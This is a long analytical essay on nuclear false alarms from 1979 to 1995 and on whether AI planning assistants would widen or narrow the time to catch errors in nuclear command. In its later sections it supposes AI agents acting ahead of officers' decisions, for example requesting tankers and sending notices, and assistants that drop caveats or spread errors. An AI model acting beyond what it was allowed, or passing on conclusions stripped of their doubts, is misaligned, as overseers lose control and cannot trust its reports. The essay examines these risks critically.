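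The documents support a different night call, five weeks earlier. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon phoned Odom to tell him that a radar had detected a single submarine-launched missile. Odom wrote that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the missile was expected to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object turned out to be an old rocket body falling out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain. Brzezinski may have merged several alarms in memory, since the one of June 1980 also began at night. The story that the president was one minute from being called is therefore weak evidence about November 1979.

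### The chip of June 1980

Brown told Carter that the possibility of a repetition "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD also got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the congressional audit office. NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the alarm but was refused for lack of funds.

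The new centre did not open until September 1980. In March, during tests at a radar site not yet in service, a simulated target was again mistaken for a real one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that NORAD called a missile display conference one minute after the simulation tape began.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip, which was in the device that prepared the messages, began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens stayed correct because their data travelled by another route, but the officers there had no display showing what their computers were sending to the other command posts.

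The first sign came on 28 May and lasted six seconds. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles while the alternate centre's showed 9,000, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter. Nobody ordered an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The fault returned six days later, at about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June:

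| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Less than 2 minutes | Bomber crews receive orders to go to their aircraft and start engines |
| 6 minutes | The same display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed |
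| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Strategic Air Command had telephoned NORAD almost at once and learned that NORAD saw no missiles. Brown wrote later that month, in *False Missile Alerts* (1980), that the right people had recognised the warning as false within two or three minutes. It still took half an hour to end the alert. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, helps explain the delay by recording that different centres kept seeing different numbers at different times.

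Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But standing procedures required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off when such a conference was called. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. In Washington, the president's airborne command post had already taxied into position, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980).

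Engineers then added software meant to catch the error. On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. The new software did not immediately identify it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD declared at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the president's aircraft did not move. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

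### Why the first repair was not enough

The two alarms had different causes. Brown's promise held in a narrow sense, since no one had fed another test attack into the live system. But in both cases NORAD's computers sent the command posts warnings that did not match the sensor data, and nothing in the system automatically blocked them. The 1979 repair closed one way for false data to enter, but it did not add a check comparing NORAD's outgoing warnings with what the sensors had detected.

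The repairs of June 1980 came much closer to doing so. New programs traced each outgoing message back to its source data, and a new screen showed NORAD's officers what the other centres were receiving. Line checks no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers left blank. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to the bombers. A permanently open telephone line let the centres override a false display by voice.

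GAO attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. It also described a badly managed computer programme with eight contractors and four contracting offices, in which NORAD had to use machines that did not meet its needs. Hart and Goldwater agreed that management was fragmented, but found no evidence that this had caused the June alarms. They blamed the obsolete equipment on slow purchasing rules, but GAO found no connection between those rules and the failures. In 1985, GAO testified that false events were still occurring.

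Even the chip explanation was less certain than it sounded. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again under test, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Replacing a part is easier and less embarrassing than explaining why one part could send bomber crews to their aircraft. The avoidance of embarrassment is one of Sagan's complaints about the official accounts.

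Odom wanted outsiders to investigate, arguing in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command could not be left to review the problems alone. His motive was partly political, since he also hoped that a commission led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, would keep Schlesinger out of the public debate that summer. Brown promised Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but would make the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

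### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites when the system falsely reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Relations with Washington were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

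Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. By his own account, he decided this within about five minutes, before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack, and he was far from sure. He reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would not use "only five missiles", in words repeated by Inter Press Service. He also distrusted the new system and thought the warning had passed its automatic checks suspiciously fast. The radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed. Investigators concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flame of a rocket engine.

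No public record shows that Soviet nuclear forces changed their readiness. Russia has released nothing like Brown's memoranda, so the case depends heavily on witnesses. The most important witness besides Petrov is General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces. In the 1990s he publicly confirmed that the alarm had happened and that Petrov had acted correctly. Superiors nevertheless criticised Petrov for not filling in the duty log during the alarm.

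Votintsev could not confirm what Petrov was thinking, and nobody can establish what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country could have decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system, rejecting the assumption, common in popular accounts, that the Soviet Union would have launched. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because senior officers could also have waited for the radars. Petrov's report certainly made it easier for them to wait, but it is much less certain that he alone prevented a war.

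### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

The last case started with a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other governments about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. The rocket's speed and separating stages looked to them like those of a missile fired from an American submarine. The Arms Control Association describes the radar picture as resembling the first phase of a US nuclear attack.

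The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear suitcase for the first time. The suitcase connected him with his defence minister and the chief of the general staff. The alarm ended once radar tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Most published estimates of how long this took are under ten minutes. Accounts disagree about whether missile submarines went on alert.

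Some observers, including Russian specialists, doubt that anyone came close to ordering a launch, and some suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the episode to distract attention from the war in Chechnya. Activating the suitcases may have been a routine step that let leaders confer. Still, this incident was the only one of the five alarms in which a head of state is known to have been consulted while the supposed missile was in the air.

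### What ended the alarms

| Alarm | Separate sensors | Time to telephone | Political situation | Operators' disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Not working | Too little to settle the matter before the predicted impact | Made an attack plausible | None at the radar |
| 1979 | Decisive | Helped | Calm, which made an attack less plausible | Followed from the sensors |
| June 1980 | Decisive | Helped | Tense after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Strong, because the numbers made no sense |
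| 1983 | Confirmed Petrov's judgment later | Carried Petrov's report up | Very tense | Decisive at first |
| 1995 | The same radars, given more time | Connected the leaders | Fairly good relations | Unclear |

Checking warnings against separate sensors has the strongest record of stopping false alarms. In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the computer's warning with data that had reached them by another path, and the two did not match. This worked because the direct sensor feeds bypassed the faulty part of the computers. On 3 June 1980, a second screen fed by the same filler messages would only have repeated the error. Satellites and radars also work on different physical principles, so a natural event that causes a false reading in one will seldom cause one in the other.

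Telephone calls helped when the person at the other end had different information. Calling NORAD helped Strategic Air Command's officers on 3 June because NORAD's screens showed no attack. In 1962, by contrast, the voice line quickly and clearly passed the radar operators' mistake on to NORAD. The Norwegian notice would have explained the radar picture, and someone in Moscow had it, but it did not reach the people who needed it even though there were weeks to pass it on.

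Political knowledge is useful mainly because it changes the estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months. At that rate, the odds that a conference concerns a real attack are about 1 in 2,700 before anyone looks at the evidence. Now suppose a grave crisis in which the chance of attack is 1 in 20 in a single week. If false alarms were no more frequent than before, a conference in that week would be about as likely to concern a real attack as a false alarm. An officer who was as sceptical then as in an ordinary year could be reckless.

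An operator's disbelief is the hardest safeguard to rely on. In June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the displays followed no logical pattern, and officers could easily dismiss a report that 220 missiles had already landed because their own building was still standing. The false attack of 1979 was harder to dismiss because it had been designed to look realistic. Petrov was right to doubt an attack of only five missiles, but a small number would not reassure a commander who expects a war to open with a single missile fired to blind radars and communications. Some Russian officers reportedly feared that a rocket detected in 1995 was such a missile.

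A planning staff usually has no independent sources, like the satellite and the radar, to check its information against. If an officer doubts a paragraph about an adversary's intentions, another paragraph based on the same cable can't serve as an independent check, just as a second screen couldn't have on 3 June.

### How close did they come?

Officials disagreed at the time about how serious the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. The people had judged the data correctly, the bombers had only started their engines, and senior leaders would have had to approve many more steps. GAO wrote that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both claims can be true, because an alarm can frighten the other side without bringing a launch order any closer, and Brezhnev's complaint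 shows that this was a real concern.

Strategic Air Command also had a good reason to start the bombers' engines. A submarine-launched missile could have destroyed the bombers on the ground within minutes, so the command preferred to move its crews first and investigate afterwards. Brown pointed out that in the 1950s and 1960s some nuclear-armed bombers had been in the air at all times, a far higher state of readiness than anything ordered in June 1980.

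Sagan replies, in the National Security Archive's summary, that officers might have done more if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse. A test at the same moment was plausible. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading towards the United States. That launch also led to a threat assessment conference. If it had happened on 3 June, the sensors would have shown real missiles while the faulty chip was generating false ones, and the check that ended the alarm would have been much harder to use.

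In the late 1970s, US plans began to include an option to launch while an attack was under way. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought this weakened earlier safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack had taken place. By this argument, requiring several people to approve a launch offers less protection if they all have to rely on the same warning and have only a few minutes to question it.

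### The alarms nobody can study

Historians can examine only the false alarms that somebody stopped, because the records, and perhaps the historians, would not have survived a nuclear war. Even without that problem, five successes would be weak evidence about the odds. If each alarm had a 45 percent chance of ending in a launch, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of stopping all five would still be 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent, which is low but not negligible. Anyone arguing for a much lower risk per alarm therefore needs evidence about the safeguards themselves, such as how many remained and whether they could have failed together.

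The cases are also a poor sample of the alarms that people stopped. Outsiders did not know about the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 until Brown's memorandum was released decades later. The record is mostly American because the United States has declassified more documents, and there is hardly any public evidence about false warnings in China, India or Pakistan. People also retell stories about heroes more often than stories about routine checks, such as a technician comparing two screens.

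The history of false alarms also cannot show how well operators distinguish a real attack from a false one, only that they have rejected the false ones. No nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so everyone who disbelieved a warning was right. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have the same perfect record as Petrov. Hart and Goldwater saw this problem in 1980. They noted an air of confusion after the command posts had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown shared their concern and told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

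## Would an assistant leave more or less time to stop an error?

In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers recognised the error within minutes, but aircraft moved before the alerts ended. An AI planning assistant could give people more time to catch a mistake, or it could shorten the time before the mistake triggers the next step.

In staff work, slack is the time between when a draft is ready and when someone acts on it. An officer who finishes an options paper at noon for a briefing at four leaves colleagues four hours to object. Drafting the paper faster with an assistant gives them more time only if the briefing stays at four.

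### Where thirty minutes would go

Nuclear command has the least time to act after a missile warning. A long-range missile from Russia would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told the NZ Herald that satellites would detect the hot exhaust of a North Korean missile within one minute, and a Russian one should be no harder to see.

Past alarms suggest how long assessment takes. After the Soviet test launches of March 1980, Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that he was on the line within a minute. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The 1979 alarm took six to eight minutes to resolve.

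The launch takes up the last part of the half hour. In 1975, RAND, a research institute, estimated that it would take about seven minutes from the decision until the missiles reached high altitude (National Security Archive, 2019). The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines.

These figures allow a rough budget:

| Minutes after launch | Step | Basis |
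|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the missiles | Blair's estimate |
| 1–9 | Officers assess the warning | Eight minutes, as in 1979 |
| 9–14 | Officers reach the president and present the options | Five minutes, assumed |
| 14–23 | The president consults and decides | What remains |
| 23–30 | The order goes out and the missiles climb clear | RAND's seven minutes |

The nine minutes left for the president are close to the "less than 10 minutes" in a Congressional Research Service report (2024) and to the ten-minute maximum Blair gave The Japan Times (2017). In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Jeffrey Lewis estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best, after the time needed to establish that an attack is under way. These are all estimates, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast would shorten every step.

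The deadline at minute 23 exists only if the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that submarines at sea would survive such an attack and that a president can always wait. They still advise keeping the option to launch promptly, because an enemy who might hit only empty silos has less reason to attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) argues that keeping missiles on high alert makes a mistaken launch more likely. Whoever is right, giving up the option to launch promptly would free far more time than any drafting tool could, because it would remove the deadline.

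### If drafting takes one minute instead of five

Suppose officers spend the five minutes before minute 14 drafting options, and an assistant cuts this to one minute. The saving would be smaller in a real surprise attack, because officers would use prepared plans. If nothing else changes, the president's time to decide grows from nine minutes to thirteen. But commanders might instead change the procedure to require a decision by minute 19. The president would then still have nine minutes, and the missiles would launch earlier.

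Commanders could have good reasons for doing this, such as keeping a margin in case communications fail. Early-warning radars offer a precedent. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, observed that earlier detection of a Soviet attack could give the United States time to fire its missiles before they were destroyed. According to the National Security Archive, a rudimentary ability to launch on warning began to emerge once new radars gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice. The radars gave commanders time to check a warning, but any launch on warning had to fit into the same fifteen minutes.

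In the war against Iran, a more recent but less direct comparison, AI greatly reduced the time the US military needed to choose targets, Agahi reports. Agahi presents the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a case of relying on AI assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence. Two cases do not establish a rule, but they are a reason to doubt that people will automatically use the time AI saves to deliberate.

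Even if the deadline does not change, the assistant may let more errors through, because people also find errors while they write. An officer who has to describe a launcher's route may notice that two reports put it in different places. Suppose that every five minutes of human attention halve the chance that a given error survives, and that the assistant saves enough drafting time to extend deliberation from nine minutes to thirteen. If officers catch errors only while deliberating, the share that survives falls from 29 percent to 16 percent. If they catch errors equally well while drafting, the old procedure gave them fourteen minutes of attention and only 14 percent survived, so the assistant would make matters slightly worse even if the president got all the saved time. If commanders shortened the procedure and left deliberation at nine minutes, 29 percent would survive, twice as many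 as before.

The halving rate is invented. Nobody has measured how many errors nuclear planners find while writing, though this could be done in exercises. Until then, the four saved minutes are an upper limit on the benefit.

Fast drafting is easier to justify when a decision takes several rounds. Chambers and colleagues describe leaders going back and forth between assessing a situation and revising their options, especially when they have hours or days. When new information makes an option outdated, a staff that needs half a day to rewrite it may keep defending it, while one that needs ten minutes can more easily discard it.

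### How an error could travel faster

The simplest danger is that a shared store of data can spread an error before anyone corrects it. Suppose an analyst records the wrong location for a missile brigade at nine in the morning, and by ten the assistants at three commands have copied it into nine documents. The analyst corrects the entry at half past ten, but the error remains in sentences that people have already pasted into their slides. Without the shared store, the three staffs would have received the report at different times, and the last to receive it might have seen only the corrected version.

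Errors can also grow when one model's output becomes another model's input. Shanahan warns that unnoticed errors under crisis pressure could produce "tightly coupled feedback loops". For example, a model might summarise a missile brigade's ordinary exercise as a possible dispersal of its missiles. A second model might then use that summary to recommend more satellite passes over the area. The extra passes would produce more reports about the brigade, which the first model might summarise as increased activity. The increase would be in American surveillance, but someone who read only the summary could not tell.

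AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, could remove some of the pauses between steps. An agent asked to keep the bomber-dispersal option up to date could check fuel at other airfields, request tanker aircraft and send a draft notice to another command before an officer had decided that dispersal was worth considering. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on what agents must not do will be much harder than directing them towards particular tasks. Nuclear command has had a similar problem without AI. In June 1980, for example, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off under standing procedures.

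An assistant could also lead staffs to prepare earlier. Chambers and colleagues recommend watching for early signs that an adversary may be about to act, and starting to plan when they appear. They acknowledge that the United States might read too much into such signs, but consider the harm limited because the staff would be planning, not executing. That is reasonable as long as the staff only makes plans. If it moves bombers or sends a submarine to sea, the adversary may see this and respond, and the response will look like confirmation of the original sign.

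Software that monitors many indicators will raise frequent false alarms even if each test is good. If an assistant checks 200 indicators a day and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the staff will get one about every five days. Officers would soon learn to ignore most of them in peacetime, but they might not in a tense week, when the assistant could produce an early readiness recommendation within seconds.

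### How it could leave more room to stop

Comparing readings from independent sensors did more than anything else to end the American alarms, and software can do it quickly. Agahi describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier ones, or look for odd patterns that suggest a broken sensor. A language model would supplement these specialised programs with a convenient way to ask for their results and a plain description of any disagreement.

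Better detection would mostly increase confidence in warnings rather than add time. Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would give "only additional seconds or minutes" in a large attack, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. They therefore suggest that the United States could prioritize reducing false alarms over gaining slightly longer warning. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* and also list greater confidence in warnings among the main opportunities. They caution that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough if technology undermines the information the human relies on.

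The assistant could also ask for confirmation before a consequential step. For example, before an officer sends the notice about dispersing bombers, it could ask which two sources support the notice and whether anyone has telephoned the command that reported the movement. Answering takes a few seconds. An ordinary checklist could ask the same questions, but the assistant could also name the reports that disagree. People tend to click through a prompt they have seen many times, so it should appear only before the few steps that are hard to reverse.

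Third, an assistant could help make waiting a fully developed option. A strike plan comes with forces, timings and expected effects, while "wait" is usually presented as a single word, which can make it look like indecision. The assistant could help the staff write down which forces the president would still have after an hour's delay, including the submarines at sea, when the next sensor report was due, and what message could go to the adversary in the meantime. Chambers and colleagues propose a handbook for nuclear crises that would set out information needs and decision points in advance. It could include options for waiting, which planners could write and check in peacetime.

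### Two replays of 1979

Two thought experiments show how the time left to stop an error can depend on the assistant's sources. Both start at the moment test data appeared on NORAD's live displays as a massive Soviet attack. Neither is a prediction about a particular model.

In the first thought experiment, the assistant receives only what is on the displays. Within seconds it produces a clear summary of the number of missiles, their expected impact times and the threatened bases. Nothing in its input contradicts the attack, since engineers had designed the test data to look realistic. It drafts the notice for a conference call and recommends sending bomber crews to their aircraft. Officers at other command posts receive both the display and the written summary, and some may mistake the summary for a second source.

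The attack would still have looked false to anyone who checked the satellites and radars, as officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon did within a minute. The alarm would therefore probably have ended at about the same time, but an assistant would probably have changed how many people had started to act by then. Anyone who had already approved a polished recommendation would also have had to reverse that approval.

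In a second thought experiment, the assistant also queries the raw sensor data. It reports that the displays show a mass attack, but the satellites show no launches and the coastal radars show no missiles. It advises the duty officer to telephone the sensor sites before moving any aircraft. This could have prevented the unnecessary take-offs of ten fighters and the president's airborne command post. But it could have saved hardly any time in recognising the error, which took the officers only a minute without it.

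The second assistant would help only if its query bypassed the computer that was showing the false attack. It would also have to distinguish a satellite that saw nothing from one that sent no data. In 1962 the other radars that might have contradicted the warning from Moorestown were out of service, so a report of "no confirmation" would have been little evidence that the warning was false. In a real attack on the sensors, officers who read the same phrase might wait when they should not.

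A fixed program could make the comparison without a language model. The second assistant is useful because it is connected to independent data. The text it writes about that data is convenient but could introduce another mistake.

### How conventional planning reaches nuclear options

Conventional-nuclear integration is the joint planning and operation of conventional and nuclear forces. In testimony to Congress in March 2025, General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, used the term more broadly to include cyber operations, space, electronic warfare and public affairs. His command was in the middle of a two-year test with seven other commands, the Joint Staff and three armed services. They were writing a procedure for developing joint options in peacetime, so that staffs could refine them in a crisis and carry them out in combat once leaders approved.

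Chambers and colleagues found in 2019 that the regional commands were good at planning but less prepared for options involving nuclear weapons, and that they had given joint planning little priority since the Cold War. Some commands had begun to take part in Strategic Command's exercises. By 2024, according to Cotton, American missile submarines were working with five commands and five allied countries in nearly simultaneous operations in the Pacific, Atlantic and Caribbean.

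Former White House official Pranay Vaddi explains in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* why nuclear and conventional planning affect each other. Suppose the United States wants to be able to destroy a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. If the intelligence is slightly out of date, planners may need two or three nuclear weapons to be reasonably sure of destroying it. If a conventional weapon already circling in the area could do the job, they would not need to reserve a nuclear weapon for that target.

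A conventional planning tool can therefore change a nuclear plan even if its users never open that plan. For example, a regional staff might use an assistant like Thunderforge to work out how many of an adversary's 20 mobile launchers its conventional forces can destroy. The assistant calculates 16, so the joint plan assigns nuclear weapons to the other four. But the assistant used an old list of available aircraft, and conventional forces can destroy only ten. Unless someone finds the mistake, the plan leaves six launchers uncovered. If it is found in the middle of a war, nuclear planners must quickly decide whether to add those six to their targets.

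Joint planning also makes the nuclear staff work at the speed of the conventional war. Conventional forces lose aircraft, fire missiles and find new targets every day, and each change may require a new version of the joint plan. An assistant could help by keeping the nuclear and conventional parts consistent. But by producing new versions quickly, it could also encourage commanders to ask for one every hour, and few staffs could check nuclear options at that rate.

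Integration also has safety advantages. Chambers and colleagues argue that ready conventional options could, in a limited number of cases, relieve the pressure to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi thinks greater efficiency might eventually allow a smaller nuclear arsenal. Neither benefit depends on hurrying the staff, so a command could seek both and still require a slow review of any change that affects nuclear targets.

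### Does AI expand "decision space"?

Officials and their supporters often say that AI will expand leaders' "decision space". In January 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, hosted a debate between Sarah Mineiro and Paul Scharre that centred on this claim. The motion was that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems (CSIS, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025).

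Mineiro spoke for the motion and would allow AI almost everywhere except in releasing weapons automatically. Mineiro argued that AI could analyze warnings faster, leaving more time for judgment, and could help with wargames, exercises and force planning. Mineiro added that engineers already used it to design computer chips and process sensor signals. Under questioning, however, Mineiro distinguished this work from generative AI, did not expect AI to help write the nuclear response, and said it would be no substitute for "actual rigorous planning". The case for the motion therefore supports sensor analysis much more strongly than an assistant that drafts options.

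Scharre agreed that gaining time was an admirable goal, but doubted that AI would achieve it. A leader must also decide whether to trust an algorithm's prediction, and this new uncertainty could use up the time saved. He noted that in 2003 the highly automated Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while human operators were nominally in control. He did not object to AI in chip design, or to autopilots, which repeat a task that engineers can test in peacetime.

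The two sides came closest to agreement on simple checks. Scharre had mentioned that in 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them across the country without noticing. The discussant, Chris Andrews, suggested that an automated reminder to keep track of the weapons might have been welcome. Scharre said such a check could be helpful. His concern was systems so complex that their operators do not understand how they fail.

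The president would remain accountable for any use of nuclear weapons, but Mineiro conceded, when the moderator asked, that one could not always trace who was responsible for the information behind the decision. Checking a claim takes longer if an officer cannot find out where it came from. The time an assistant saves is the drafting time it removes minus the extra time people spend deciding whether to believe the draft. If it removes four minutes of drafting and adds three minutes of checking, leaders gain one minute. If people skip the checking, leaders gain all four minutes but accept more risk.

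Cotton's testimony includes an expansion of "Presidential decision space" among the aims of modernising NC3, along with a promise to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Both can happen if staffs finish sooner and the president's deadline does not move. But accelerating the whole process, including the president's part, would leave the president less time to think. The testimony gives no measure for distinguishing between these outcomes.

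"Decision space" can also mean better information or more options, and the Pentagon was seeking better information before language models were widely used. Chambers and colleagues report that in early 2018 it approved requirements for a visual tool to help presidents understand a nuclear crisis. A clearer picture may well help a president who has only nine minutes, but reading six more options could use up that time.

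The claim is weakest for a surprise attack, where flight time is fixed and the options already exist. It is much more plausible for a crisis that lasts days, when an assistant could free hours of staff time. A command could test the claim in exercises by recording how long leaders have between receiving a complete set of options and having to choose. The test should run for months, because commanders would probably start with the old schedule and would shorten it only after learning how quickly the drafts arrive.

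## How is information filtered on its way up, and what would an assistant change?

More time helps a leader only if the account they receive is fair. A commander who reads two pages instead of sixty reports relies on the people who chose what went into those pages, and those people relied on others before them. An AI planning assistant would make some of these choices. Human staffs have long left out doubts as reports move up the chain, and experiments now show how often language models do the same.

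### Why staffs pass up conclusions

Sixty reports at three minutes each would take a commander three hours to read, so a staff has to condense them. James March and Herbert Simon described the drawback in *Organizations* (1958), a founding work of organisation theory. People draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on the conclusion without the evidence, which March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. One of their examples is a survey whose questionnaires are edited several times before they become printed tables. Someone who sees only the tables cannot tell which answers were hard to classify.

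Someone who receives only a conclusion can do little to check it and mostly has to judge whether the sender is competent. March and Simon saw that this gives a lot of influence to whoever is closest to the raw facts, even if they are very junior.

Suppose a satellite analyst writes that eight vehicles in a forest may be missile launchers, and that cloud hid a third of the area. The analyst's section chief reports eight probable launchers. The regional command reports that a missile battalion has left its garrison, and a slide at Strategic Command in Nebraska is headed "Dispersal under way". Each change is small and defensible. If each of four layers has an 80 percent chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat has only about a 41 percent chance of reaching the top.

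Some doubts never get into the first report. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, some experts feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly would imply more precision than they have, so decision-makers have to guess how strong the evidence is. Officers may also leave out what a superior does not want to hear, or what would hurt their own service. Information can also fail to make it down the chain of command, as happened with the notice about the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

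### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers at a conference in Moscow that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered the KGB and Soviet military intelligence to watch for signs of a surprise attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Much of the inside evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published some of the KGB's orders in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991).

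Headquarters in Moscow sent its stations abroad a list of things to check regularly, including lights in government offices at night, cars parked outside ministries, the movements of senior officials and activity at blood banks. It also wanted to know how much blood donors were paid, apparently unaware that British donors are unpaid.

Gordievsky said his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway, because headquarters had asked for them and contradicting headquarters would not help anyone's career. The alarming reports worried Moscow, which asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he too thought the exercise was a waste of time, but that such orders were not open to discussion.

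In the satellite example, a conclusion moved up without its evidence. RYAN had almost the opposite fault, because officers reported what they saw without their own judgment of what it meant. Analysts in Moscow had to interpret a lit window in London, although the officer who had seen it knew more about British office hours. Reports from several capitals could also look like independent confirmation even though the same questionnaire had prompted them all.

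The KGB also used a computer model to reduce the balance of power to a single number. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group that reviews American intelligence, described the model in a secret 1990 report that the government released in 2015. The model used about 40,000 weighted items to score Soviet strength against an American score of 100. Soviet officials reportedly thought their country would be safe at 60, but by 1984 its score had fallen to 45. A leader who saw only that score could not tell which items had produced it or how reliable they were.

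### How serious was the scare over Able Archer?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to Gordievsky, on the night of 8 November Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent telegram that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. The telegram said one possible explanation was that the countdown to a nuclear strike had begun.

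The Advisory Board found that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had raised their readiness during the exercise. Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed some of this activity and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Board thought his decision was right but based more on instinct than on information. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

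Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were really afraid. Nate Jones, who obtained many of the American documents, argues in *Able Archer 83* (2016) that the danger was real. Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Soviet allies, argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet commanders had watched NATO run similar exercises for years and recognised this one as another exercise, and that RYAN was still too rudimentary in 1983 to drive decisions. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 also judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, although the Board later criticised it as overconfident.

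There is good evidence that some air units took precautions, but much weaker evidence that the Politburo expected an attack. Gordievsky saw the telegrams sent to London, but not how the leaders in Moscow interpreted the replies. His testimony about his own office is stronger. Both he and Wolf had reasons to present themselves later as sceptics, but they had taken part in the work they described.

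If Miles is right, someone between the KGB stations and the Politburo gave the indicators little weight, and this filtering kept bad information away from the leaders. A system that sent every report of a lit window directly to the Politburo would have removed that protection.

### The perfect scores at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency test. Investigators had been looking into illegal drugs when they found test answers in officers' text messages. The Air Force first said that 34 officers had cheated or known about the cheating. By the end of the month the number had risen to 92, nearly half of the base's launch officers.

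The pass mark was 90 percent. Most of the officers could probably have passed without cheating, but they believed their commanders expected 100 and used the scores to decide promotions. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, said after visiting the missile bases that officers had cheated to get perfect scores rather than just to pass. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom for poor oversight, though it did not accuse them of cheating. The head of the missile wing resigned.

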